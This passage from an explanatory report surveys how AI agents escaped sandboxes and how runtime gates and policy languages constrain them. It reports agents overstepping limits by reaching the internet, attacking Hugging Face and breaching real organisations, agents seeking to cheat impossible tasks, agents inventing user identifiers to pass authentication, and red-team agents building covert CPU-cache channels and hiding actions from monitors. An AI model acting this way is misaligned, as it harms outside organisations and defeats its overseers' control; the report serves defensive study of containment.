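| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects the two events, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |

On 9 July, the agent had full control of the virtual machine, but the network controls still blocked its direct connection. Placing these controls outside the sandbox was sound. However, they allowed traffic to Artifactory, which could reach the internet. The mistake was to assume that a service installed to deliver packages would do nothing else on an agent's behalf. The Stack reports that two weeks earlier, an OpenAI engineer had publicly described the company's defences against almost exactly this scenario.

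OpenAI had also assumed that separate runs could not communicate. Some of the evidence against this comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Agents first noticed each other through traces of other runs' downloads in the package service. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat.

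The message board made any weakness that one agent found available to every agent that could read the board. An operator who estimates the chance of escape one run at a time would miss this. The shared service did damage both as a route to the internet and as a link between runs.

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the evaluation, cut off all outbound traffic from the research containers and blocked their access to Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment. It also required these workloads to run in microVMs. It shut down the last copy of a model from the family involved on 29 July. Its new rules prohibit high-risk workloads from having "direct or transitive" internet access. This improves on the old rule because it covers indirect paths as well as direct connections. However, OpenAI has to know every path to enforce it, and in September it turned out to have missed name lookup.

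### Isolation that did not exist

Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to find new flaws to get out, Anthropic's models could already reach the internet from a test environment that was assumed to be offline. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems. Trying to reach an outside server from inside the environment before each run would presumably have revealed the connection months earlier.

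A similar incident occurred at Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were looking for hidden information in a simulated network and had been told they had no internet access. A configuration error had left the environment connected to the internet, and a fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. A model broke into the real website through a basic flaw, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI that models from other companies had been involved in related incidents in the same environment.

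The agent was mistaken, and the operator caused its mistake. The false statement about internet access may have made things worse, because it gave the model a reason to treat every system it could reach as simulated.

In an evaluation that began on 25 July, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt specified which simulated networks the agents could attack, but not how they could use the internet. The institute identified 19 events in which models went out of scope, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The institute had relied on the agents to follow the prompt, with no network control to enforce its limits. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained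 the activity within about an hour.

### OpenAI's isolation tests

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The fullest press account is Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026). Teams of cooperating agents tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents the system was supposed to isolate them from. Some tests began with an agent that already controlled its host machine and had got past the monitors, to see whether the outer defences would still keep it offline.

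OpenAI helped the agents a great deal by giving them the source code of its infrastructure, details of its configuration and documents describing possible weaknesses. The agents worked on isolated copies of the research systems and used hundreds of billions of tokens in total.

For the communication tests, OpenAI placed agents in separate microVMs on the same host and asked them to exchange made-up secrets without a network connection or shared writable files. They succeeded through four classes of channel:

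- the processor's cache
- the response time of shared storage
- competition for processor time within a shared container
- a cache of web security certificates in OpenAI's offline copy of the web

In most of these tests, OpenAI either pointed the agents to the channel or gave them a protocol for using it. Tom's Hardware also reports that most of the channels were slow and hard for models to exploit. The tests show that the channels exist and that current models can use them, but they are weak evidence of how often an unaided agent would find one. Even a slow channel can leak a key or password, because these are so small. Channels of this kind can also be fast. In 2017, researchers showed that a cache channel between two of Amazon's virtual machines could be fast enough to carry a remote login session.

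Programs in two virtual machines on the same physical machine can communicate even when the virtual machines have no network link and no common files. Isolation proofs leave out this kind of channel. It needs a cooperating program at each end, so a hijacked agent could use it to steal data only if the attacker also had a program running on the same physical machine. Two copies of an adversarial model might meet this condition more easily if the operator runs many copies on each host.

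The attempts to reach the internet had a less clear outcome. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said its agents found no route that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". They did find routes that were harder to exploit or conceal. OpenAI had kept certain connections after July for metrics, logging and authentication, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found flaws giving limited internet access in "almost every one of these services".

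OpenAI's claim therefore depends partly on its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research have not verified the fixes.

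The agents also escaped from virtual machines and found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression library. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without realising that it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. Affected programs include Envoy, a popular network proxy. Operators often put such proxies at the edge of a sandbox, so a flaw in a compression library they use is also a flaw in the sandbox's boundary.

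OpenAI reported the virtual-machine flaws to the projects concerned and helped to fix them. To detect covert communication, it added checks for signs that models were trying to collaborate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. These checks may catch agents that discuss their plans, but they don't remove the shared hardware.

### Training without the internet

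OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. In its 23 October post, it said that "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access". The models now practise browsing on a stored copy of part of the web, and can communicate only with approved agents. OpenAI intends to keep this policy until its safeguards improve enough to justify wider access, though Engadget notes that it hasn't said what improvements that would require. Anthropic had cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations two weeks earlier, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*.

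The new arrangement removes the agents' need for the live web, which had justified many of the old network openings. The research systems still have some connection to outside networks because staff operate and monitor experiments remotely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher cited in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said that complete physical separation would require stationing research teams at the data centres, and doubted that the extra security would be worth the expense.

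Stronger containment has already slowed OpenAI's research. In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly to harden its research environments. The September escape led to another pause of eleven days. An offline copy of the web would be useless for an invoice assistant, because the bank has to receive the payment. The assistant's operator can limit its connections to the outside but can't remove them all, so the operator has to check what passes through them.

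OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about its own models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says the Hugging Face incident showed that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone, and that it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

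## Which rules a monitor can enforce

To check what leaves a sandbox, an operator needs a gate and a rule for it to apply. Some rules cannot be enforced by any gate, because a gate must decide on each action before the rest of the run has happened. Computer scientists worked out many of these limits for ordinary programs decades ago, and most of them also apply to agents.

### Monitors that halt a program

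Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and operating-system kernels work this way. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next, or what it would have done with other inputs. The rules it can enforce therefore meet three conditions:

- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
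- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair the violation. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation stand in the hope of a repair.
- Every violation occurs after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce nothing else.

Schneider describes monitors as simple state machines. For the rule "send no messages after reading a file", the machine has one state for "no file read yet" and another for "file read". The first time the program reads a file, the machine moves to the second state and stays there. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it. Several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules at once, so each of the invoice assistant's three rules could have its own monitor.

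The first condition excludes rules about information flow. Whether the assistant's emails reveal the user's salary depends on whether it would have written different emails if the salary had been different, which a single run doesn't show. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file, but that rule also blocks harmless messages.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose the assistant must report every failed payment within ten minutes. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but halting the assistant doesn't prevent it because time keeps passing. If the limit were ten steps, the monitor could enforce it by halting the assistant before the eleventh. Rule 3, which forbids sending anything after the user revokes access, is enforceable because the gate only has to control the sending, not when the user revokes access.

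### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can suppress actions and insert them later. They call such a monitor an *edit automaton*. It must be *sound*, meaning its output always obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could enforce most rules by suppressing everything.

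One of their examples is the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only halt programs can't enforce this, because a program that hasn't yet performed the audit may still do so later. An edit automaton can enforce it by suppressing each action while reporting to the program that the action succeeded. When the program performs the audit, the automaton releases all the suppressed actions in order. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect.

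This method works for any *renewal property* that a program can check on finite runs, provided that doing nothing obeys the property. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is any rule that requires a series of complete transactions.

The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a renewal property if one confirmation covers all earlier payments. The monitor holds payments until the program produces a confirmation, then releases them all together. But if each payment needs its own confirmation, the program can keep making new payments before the previous ones are confirmed. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same difficulty for programs that open and close resources. If a program always opens the next resource before closing the last,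 the resources are never all closed at once, and a monitor that waits for that moment will never release anything.

For agents, a more serious problem is that holding an action back only works if nobody outside has to respond to it. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Similarly, a monitor can't hold a payment until the bank confirms it, because the bank can't confirm a payment it hasn't received. Holding actions back works better for changes inside the sandbox. For example, a monitor could keep an agent's file edits in a temporary copy until the whole set is complete.

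### Gates for tool-using agents

Ray therefore assumes that a gate must decide on each action immediately and can't undo it afterwards. The gate receives the list of actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the recipient is on the approved list. Ray first considers the case in which the answers are always correct, and adapts the two requirements as follows:

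- A gate is *sound* if, for every possible sequence of proposals, the actions that take effect never break the rule.
- A gate is *transparent* if, whenever the agent's proposals already obey the rule, it allows each of them unchanged.

A history is *good* if it has not yet made a violation certain. By Ray's theorem, a rule that permits at least one run has a sound and transparent gate exactly when the rule is a safety property and a program can decide whether any given history is good. If the gate has to be written in a particular policy language, that language must also be able to express the test for good histories.

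These conditions are sufficient. The gate tests whether the history would still be good after the proposed action, and blocks the action if it would not. The history therefore stays good, and the gate never blocks an agent that obeys the rule.

The rule must be a safety property. If it weren't, some infinite run would break the rule even though each of its finite beginnings could continue into an obedient run. Suppose an agent proposes the actions of this bad run one at a time. At every step, the gate receives exactly the inputs it would receive in some obedient run, where transparency requires it to allow the action, so it allows the action here too. The whole bad run takes effect, and the gate is therefore not sound. Random choices don't help, because a transparent gate must allow an obedient run with probability one.

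The payment rule is a simple example. An assistant that pays and then confirms starts with the same proposal as one that pays and never confirms, so the gate has to treat them alike. If the gate allows the payment, it is not sound. If it refuses the payment or substitutes a non-equivalent action, it is not transparent. Substituting an equivalent payment doesn't solve the problem.

The operator therefore has to settle for a different rule. Schneider gives a similar example in which a seller, once paid, may do nothing except provide the service. The assistant's gate could likewise refuse every other action after a payment until the assistant sends the confirmation. The assistant could still comply without ever confirming, but only by stopping altogether. The operator could also replace the payment tool with one that both pays and confirms. The confirmation then depends on ordinary code, which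 is easier to test than an agent.

### Checking the rules themselves

A policy writer may mistakenly write a rule whose conditions can never all be true, so the rule never blocks anything. Ray proves that no tool can automatically detect such rules for every policy in a language with two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero.

The proof uses the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. Two such counters and a finite list of instructions are enough to simulate any computer program, so Ray can convert a program into a policy that blocks something if and only if the program halts. A tool that could always determine whether a policy ever blocks anything would therefore solve the halting problem. The gate can still enforce such a policy,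 because it only has to update the counters after each action and check the result.

Rules 2 and 3 are easier to analyse. Rule 3 needs no counters, and the daily totals for rule 2 only go up, since each new day gets a new total. For rule 2, two simplifications leave a finite number of cases to check:

- If the cap is €1,000 and amounts are in whole euros, all totals above €1,000 are equivalent, so the tool can treat them as €1,001.
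- All recipients have the same cap and separate totals, so if payments to any recipient can exceed the cap, they can do so when there is only one recipient. The tool therefore needs to consider only one.

Ray shows that a broader class of rules is decidable for similar reasons. In this class, totals never decrease, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and a payment to one recipient doesn't affect another's totals. The analysis needs memory that grows polynomially with the length of the policy, though its running time may grow exponentially. Ray judges that common least-privilege rules in existing policy languages fit this class.

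Policy authors can easily write a rule outside this class by accident. The rule "never refund more than the customer has paid" compares two totals. Each total only goes up, but the difference between them can go down, so a language that allows such comparisons freely can become as expressive as one with counters that go down. A tool may still be able to analyse this particular rule, but no tool could analyse every policy in such a language.

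### Rules that need judgement

To enforce rule 1, on personal data, a gate can block messages that a judge model scores at or above a threshold. It will miss some violations and block some legitimate messages. Lowering the threshold reduces the misses but increases the false blocks.

Ray measured this trade-off for the judge Gemma-2-9B on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents:

| Target miss rate | Violations missed | Legitimate instructions blocked |
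|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 56% |
| 20% | 12% | 17% |
| 30% | 25% | 5% |

The last column is rough, because the test included only 17 legitimate instructions.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking legitimate actions for a given body of evidence. A gate achieves it by blocking when the evidence is sufficiently more likely under a violation than under a legitimate action. No combination of judges can do better with the same evidence, and most real judges presumably fall short of this limit.

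The choice of judge makes a large difference. In another test, Ray aimed for a 10% miss rate on 60 tool calls. A judge with 3 billion parameters blocked 58% of the legitimate calls, while one with 7 billion blocked 3%. Performance on one kind of violation may not carry over to another. Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to detect harmful content, missed 15% of the violations in this set but 46% of the injected instructions in AgentDojo, with false-block rates of about 10% on both.

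If a judge misses 2% of violations, the chance that it misses at least one of 50 independent violations is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If each of the 50 actions had only a one-in-ten chance of being a violation, the figure would be about 10%. If all 50 were identical violations and the judge always gave the same answer, the chance would remain 2%, but an adversarial agent would probably vary its attempts.

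To keep the chance of missing any violation below 5% over 50 independent attempts, the miss rate must be about 0.1%. Conformal calibration can guarantee such a rate without assuming independence, but it needs many collected violations. If a new violation is exchangeable with *n* collected ones, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places when they are all ranked by the judge's score. If the threshold is the *k*th lowest collected score, the chance that the new violation scores below it is therefore at most *k*/(*n* + 1). Even with *k* = 1, guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 collected violations.

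A 5% target requires at least 19 violations for calibration. With fewer, the method can meet the target only by blocking everything. Every judge in Ray's AgentDojo test did so at this target, because AgentDojo has 35 violations and Ray used half of them for each calibration. Calibrating on whole tasks instead of single steps needs much less data when tasks are long, since 19 tasks can be enough for a 5% target regardless of their length. However, the collected tasks must then be exchangeable with future ones. Both guarantees are averages over possible calibration sets, so an operator with an unlucky set may get a worse threshold.

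### When a refusal changes the next proposal

The trade-off curve and the conformal bound can both mislead when an agent reacts to refusals. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes this behaviour on τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Models made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and found other unsafe routes after a gate blocked the direct one.

Ray analyses an artificial example in which the judge gives 40% of first proposals a high score and the rest a low score. Of the high-scoring proposals, 80% are violations, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. Without a gate, the chance of a violation is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%. A gate that blocks high-scoring proposals appears to reduce this to 12%.

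But after a refusal, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets a low score. If the first proposal scored high, the second is a violation 60% of the time. The gate allows it, which adds 0.4 × 0.6 to the risk, for a total of 36%. This added risk did not show up in the judge's results on first proposals, which were accurate. A conformal bound calibrated on first proposals would fail in the same way, because the violations that follow a refusal all score low, so they are not exchangeable with the earlier ones.

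The gate can do better by recording its refusals. If it also blocks the second proposal whenever the first scored high, the risk falls back to 12%, but the gate blocks 24 legitimate proposals per 100 tasks instead of 8. To bring the risk down to 5%, the best gate with a full record blocks about 55 legitimate proposals per 100 tasks, while the best gate that uses only the current score and step number blocks about 86.

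These calculations require a model of how the agent responds to refusals. Nobody has one for real agents, so an operator has to run the agent with the gate in place and measure the results. Rules 2 and 3 don't require such a model, because a sound gate enforces them for every sequence of proposals.

### Does undecidability rule out containment?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no one could fully contain an AI system far more intelligent than any human. They call a machine *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that its program will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure for deciding whether a program will cause harm.

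Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will harm people. Take any program *T*, and write a new program that runs *T* and then harms people. The new program causes harm exactly if *T* halts, so a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem. They also assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so the detector would have to handle all of them.

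In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge objects that engineers only need to understand the particular programs they build. Pythagoras's theorem, for example, has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) similarly propose building systems from operations proven to be aligned and requiring every system to halt after a finite number of steps. These proposals don't help much with current coding agents, which routinely write and run new programs and rely on models not built from proven parts.

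A gate offers a more direct answer because it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. In the example from the proof, it can let *T* run and refuse the harmful action if the program proposes it, without determining in advance whether *T* halts. "Never take the harmful action" is a safety property, and checking whether a history obeys it is easy, so by Ray's theorem a sound and transparent gate exists. The impossibility result applies to deciding, before a program runs, whether it is safe, so it doesn't rule out a gate that decides on one action at a time.

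This answer works only if the gate can recognise a harmful action when the agent proposes it. The harm an email does may depend on how its reader responds, so the gate must rely on a judge that can make mistakes. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods are possible, but their error rate can at best be made arbitrarily small, never zero. In an earlier version, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) noted that people use smartphones without proof that they are safe, but doubted that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligent machine.

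If the agent asks to run a program somewhere the gate can't monitor, such as a rented server, the gate again has to decide in advance whether anything the program might do is harmful. It could refuse all such requests, which would block many harmless programs, or require a proof that the program obeys the rules. If the operator can route the server's side effects through the gate, the gate can allow the program to run and check each action as it comes.

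## Policies checked before each tool call

A gate can enforce rule 2, the daily cap on payments to each recipient, without mistakes, but the operator first has to translate the rule from English into something a program can evaluate.

### From a sentence to a decision

The requirement "It pays no recipient more than a fixed cap in one day" is ambiguous. A recipient could be a bank account or a company with several accounts. A day could be a calendar day or any 24-hour period. A payment could count when the gate releases it or when the bank completes it. If the operator chooses accounts, calendar days and released payments, with a cap of €1,000, the formal rule is that for every account *r* and day *d*, the transfers to *r* that the gate releases on *d* total at most €1,000.

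The gate applies the running-total check from the proof of rule 2, with a separate total for each account and day. It also refuses amounts that aren't positive. Here are three proposals from the same day:

| Proposed transfer | Check | Decision | Stored totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600 to account A | 0 + 600 ≤ 1,000 | Allow | A: 600 |
| €500 to account A | 600 + 500 > 1,000 | Refuse | A: 600 |
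| €500 to account B | 0 + 500 ≤ 1,000 | Allow | A: 600, B: 500 |

If both accounts belong to the same supplier, that supplier has received €1,100. Most people would say the assistant broke the rule as written in English, even though the gate enforced the formal version correctly.

The gate also has to update the total before it releases the money. Otherwise, two simultaneous proposals could both pass against the old total. This means a transfer the bank later rejects still counts toward the cap unless the gate subtracts it.

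### Rules for individual calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which people write such rules by hand. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. In one example, a money transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user for confirmation. Other responses stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider its plan. Reconsidering offers little protection if the agent has been hijacked, because the attacker's text may still influence the model.

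The conditions are ordinary Python functions that receive the user's request and the record of the run so far. For rule 2, the function would add up the day's earlier transfers to the same account. It would need a record that persists across runs, or the total would reset to zero with every new task.

Wang and colleagues define formally what each rule does, but their evidence that rules catch dangerous actions comes from tests. They wrote rules for 25 kinds of risky code and report stopping over 90% of unsafe executions. In their detailed results, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share is 91% excluding two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw. On inspection, they judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless.

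They wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test is better evidence of what the language can express than of how well the rules would catch unfamiliar attacks. Some conditions also look easy to evade. For example, a check for destructive commands may search the program's text for a particular command. An adversarial agent could evade it by writing a program that assembles the command from pieces as it runs.

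*Progent* (2025) wraps each of the agent's tools in a check that allows or forbids calls according to their arguments. The invoice assistant's policy could allow transfers only to listed accounts and forbid deleting emails. A condition on a single call can limit each payment to €1,000, but it can't limit the day's total. Progent also allows policies to change during a run, so the operator could presumably lower the limit for account A to €400 after the first payment.

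Progent can also have a language model write a policy for each request. This supports *least privilege*, the principle of giving a program only the access its task needs. A request to summarise invoices, for example, doesn't need the payment tool. The model can revise the policy as results come in, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's result may cause the model to loosen the restrictions. The same paper notes that Progent's guarantee depends on the policy being correct and complete, and covers tool calls but not the text the agent writes.

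*MasDrift* (2026) withholds tool results from the model that writes the policy. At the start of each run, the model writes one rule per tool, having seen only the user's request and the tools' names and descriptions. If a rule is missing or malformed, that tool requires the user's confirmation. This fail-closed design is sensible, but it does not protect against a well-formed rule that permits too much.

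### Cedar and offline analysis

Amazon designed its policy language, Cedar, for ordinary applications, but a gate for an agent can use it too. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. Rule 2 might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.amount > 0 &&
       context.paidToday + context.amount <= 1000 };
```

Cedar doesn't store the day's payments, so the gate has to look up the total for the account and supply it as `paidToday`. If the gate supplies a total that is too low, Cedar can apply the rule correctly and still allow too much.

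According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error, for example because the amount is missing. This is safe for the policy above, because Cedar refuses a transfer that no policy permits. But if the operator had instead written a general permission to make transfers and a separate ban on exceeding the cap, Cedar would ignore the ban when it caused an error, and the payment would go through. Cedar's validator can catch some of these mistakes before deployment.

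Cedar's main attraction is that a solver can analyse policies before anyone uses them. A compiler translates the policies into logical formulas, and the solver searches for a request that one version allows and another refuses. If a colleague changes `<=` to `<` in the policy above, the solver can find a payment that brings the total to exactly €1,000. If no such request exists, the two versions are equivalent, which makes it much safer to reorganise a long policy. However, two equivalent policies may both treat accounts A and B as different recipients when the operator meant them to count as one, and the solver cannot detect that mistake.

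*Cedar* (2024) reports using Lean, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to prove important properties of the Cedar policy language. The proofs apply to a model of Cedar written in Lean, but applications run a separate Rust implementation. Amazon's developers test whether the two agree by running both on the same generated inputs. The paper's experiments compare Cedar's speed with that of two other policy languages, so they don't show how much Cedar would reduce unsafe actions by agents.

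### Rules about what led to an action

Some rules depend on earlier events. For example, a company might let a coding agent publish its changes only after security scans have covered every recent edit. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built a monitor called FORGE for such rules (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes an earlier version called PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems).

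FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, and links each event to earlier ones that may have influenced it. The operator writes the policy in Datalog, a language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE takes four steps:

1. It holds the action until the graph includes everything that led to it.
2. It collects facts about the action, the authenticated user and the relevant history.
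3. It derives everything that follows from these facts under the policy.
4. It blocks the action if a denial follows, releases it if only a permission follows, and otherwise applies a default.

The third step always finishes because Datalog is decidable. But Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so the operator would have to track timestamps by hand to enforce rule 2.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never executes if the policy denies it, provided that every action is checked and the facts used by the policy are accurate. An extra link in the graph may cause an unnecessary refusal, while a missing link may hide a violation. FORGE intercepts the tool calls of several agent frameworks and the web requests of two common libraries, but code that opens a network connection directly bypasses it. An adversarial coding agent could write such code, so the operator also needs a sandbox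 that blocks direct connections.

The facts a policy relies on can also be uncertain. If a classifier decides whether a message contains personal data, FORGE reduces its answer to yes or no. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) instead calculate an upper bound on the chance of a violation, without assuming that errors are independent. Suppose a leak occurs only if two detectors both miss it, and their miss rates are 2% and 3%. The chance of a leak would be 0.06% if the errors were independent, but it could be as high as 2% if both detectors tend to miss the same messages.

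### Verified code and learned models

*VeriGuard* (2025), from Google, uses generated code to decide whether an agent's actions are allowed. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the system writes and verifies a policy before the agent runs, then uses it to monitor the agent's actions.

For rule 2, the code's specification could require the new total to be at most the cap whenever the function returns "allow". Verification would detect a function that compared only the current payment with the cap, but not a specification that counted accounts when the operator meant companies. The policy also has to be finite and fixed in advance, so this approach is poorly suited to unanticipated tasks.

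In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues also turn company policy documents into code that checks each action. They demonstrate the method on airline customer service.

AgentGuard, a 2025 system, estimates how likely an agent is to fail. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, AgentGuard observes the agent at work and builds a Markov decision process, which models the agent's possible situations, its choices in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. A program then calculates the chance of a specified outcome from the current situation.

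Suppose an operator has records of 200 runs of the invoice assistant. In 20 of them, the assistant paid without looking up the supplier, and 6 of these payments were wrong. All other payments were correct. The estimated chance of a wrong payment is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, at the start of a run, but 30% once the assistant skips the lookup. A monitor with a 10% threshold would intervene then, even though skipping the lookup breaks none of the three rules.

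The calculation is exact for the model, but the model is only an estimate of how the agent behaves. A new language model or an attacker's instructions could change that behaviour and make the old observations misleading. AgentGuard updates its model during operation. A similar system, *ProbGuard* (2025), uses records collected before deployment and doesn't update them. When ProbGuard detects a high risk, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt, which the agent may ignore.

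### What happens to the task

The tests of these systems used very different tasks, so their results are not a ranking:

| System and test | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Fell from 0–79% of tasks, depending on the hazard, to 0% | Safe tasks: 58.6% without, 54.3% with | Milliseconds |
| FORGE, injected attacks on GPT-4o | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Tasks without attacks: 83.7% without, 62.5% with | Mean run time rose from 5.9 to 7.7 s |
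| FORGE, drug-safety research | Unauthorised database accesses fell from 40 to 0 in 15 runs | 15 of 15 in both cases | Mean run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 s |
| ProbGuard, household agent | Fell by 65% | 80.4% with | Not reported |

The test with injected attacks used the AgentDojo benchmark. In most of the 0.9% of attacks counted as successes, FORGE had blocked the attacker's calls, but the benchmark counted the attempt. The remaining 0.2% worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check.

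A much simpler defence in the same test used a language model to choose the permitted tools from the user's request. This reduced successful attacks to 3.1%, and the agent completed 73.4% of tasks when not under attack. For many operators, FORGE's additional protection may not be worth completing fewer tasks.

FORGE takes less than a millisecond to make a typical decision on an airline customer-service workload. Most of the additional run time seems to come from what the agent does after a refusal, such as in the drug-safety test, where it had to request approval and try again.

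A blocked agent sometimes never finishes its task. In the τ-Bench experiment in which models made up user identifiers, the gate intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the two fairly small open-weight models completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* suggests checking every identifier against an authoritative list. None of the seven systems it compares fully does this.

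Palumbo and colleagues found nearly the opposite on a later version of the same benchmark. With FORGE, the average success rate of three frontier models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. FORGE returns the reason for a refusal, so the agent can correct its mistake. Agent-C, another system in the review, constrains the model as it writes a tool call, so it produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

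Better models probably explain part of the difference. The customer-service tests also mainly involved agents that made mistakes, and an adversarial agent could use the explanation for a refusal to work out which condition to evade.

### Evidence on the specification gap

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, calls specification the main bottleneck. It cites Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language. GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model with additional training reached 34.2%. If the translation is wrong, a verifier can classify a dangerous plan as safe.

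These percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would mistranslate rule 2, because Planetarium tests descriptions of planning problems rather than security rules, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The review gives this evidence its lowest grade of certainty, partly because it comes from a single benchmark, and gives the same grade to the evidence on blocked agents. The review is also incomplete, since a repeated search found ten relevant studies, including AgentGuard, that the original search had missed.

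The AgentSpec experiments are closer to the task an operator faces. Wang and colleagues wrote some rules by hand and had OpenAI's o1 write others. In the household test, the handwritten rules prevented every hazardous action, while o1's rules identified 71% of the risks. In the driving test, the handwritten rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios, and o1's rules did so in five. A newer model might well do better, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees a generated policy will satisfy least privilege. If a model writes a new policy for every request, users are unlikely to review each one carefully.

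Operators could narrow the gap by giving the translator less freedom. NL2LTL, a translation tool in the review, matches sentences to a set of rule templates. A template for rule 2 could read "at most [amount] to each [account or company] per [calendar day or 24 hours]". The operator then has to choose between accounts and companies, and an expert has to check the code behind the template only once. Palumbo and colleagues recommend also checking that every requirement in the original text has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the text.

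Narrow domains should also help, because there are fewer tools and the organisation has often written down its rules already. For the airline and retail tests, Palumbo and colleagues translated hundreds of lines of policy into Datalog. The success rate rose with FORGE, which suggests that most of the rules were right, because many wrong rules would probably have blocked correct actions and lowered the rate. This is only indirect evidence, and it would rarely reveal rules that were too permissive, because an agent trying to help rarely exploits them.

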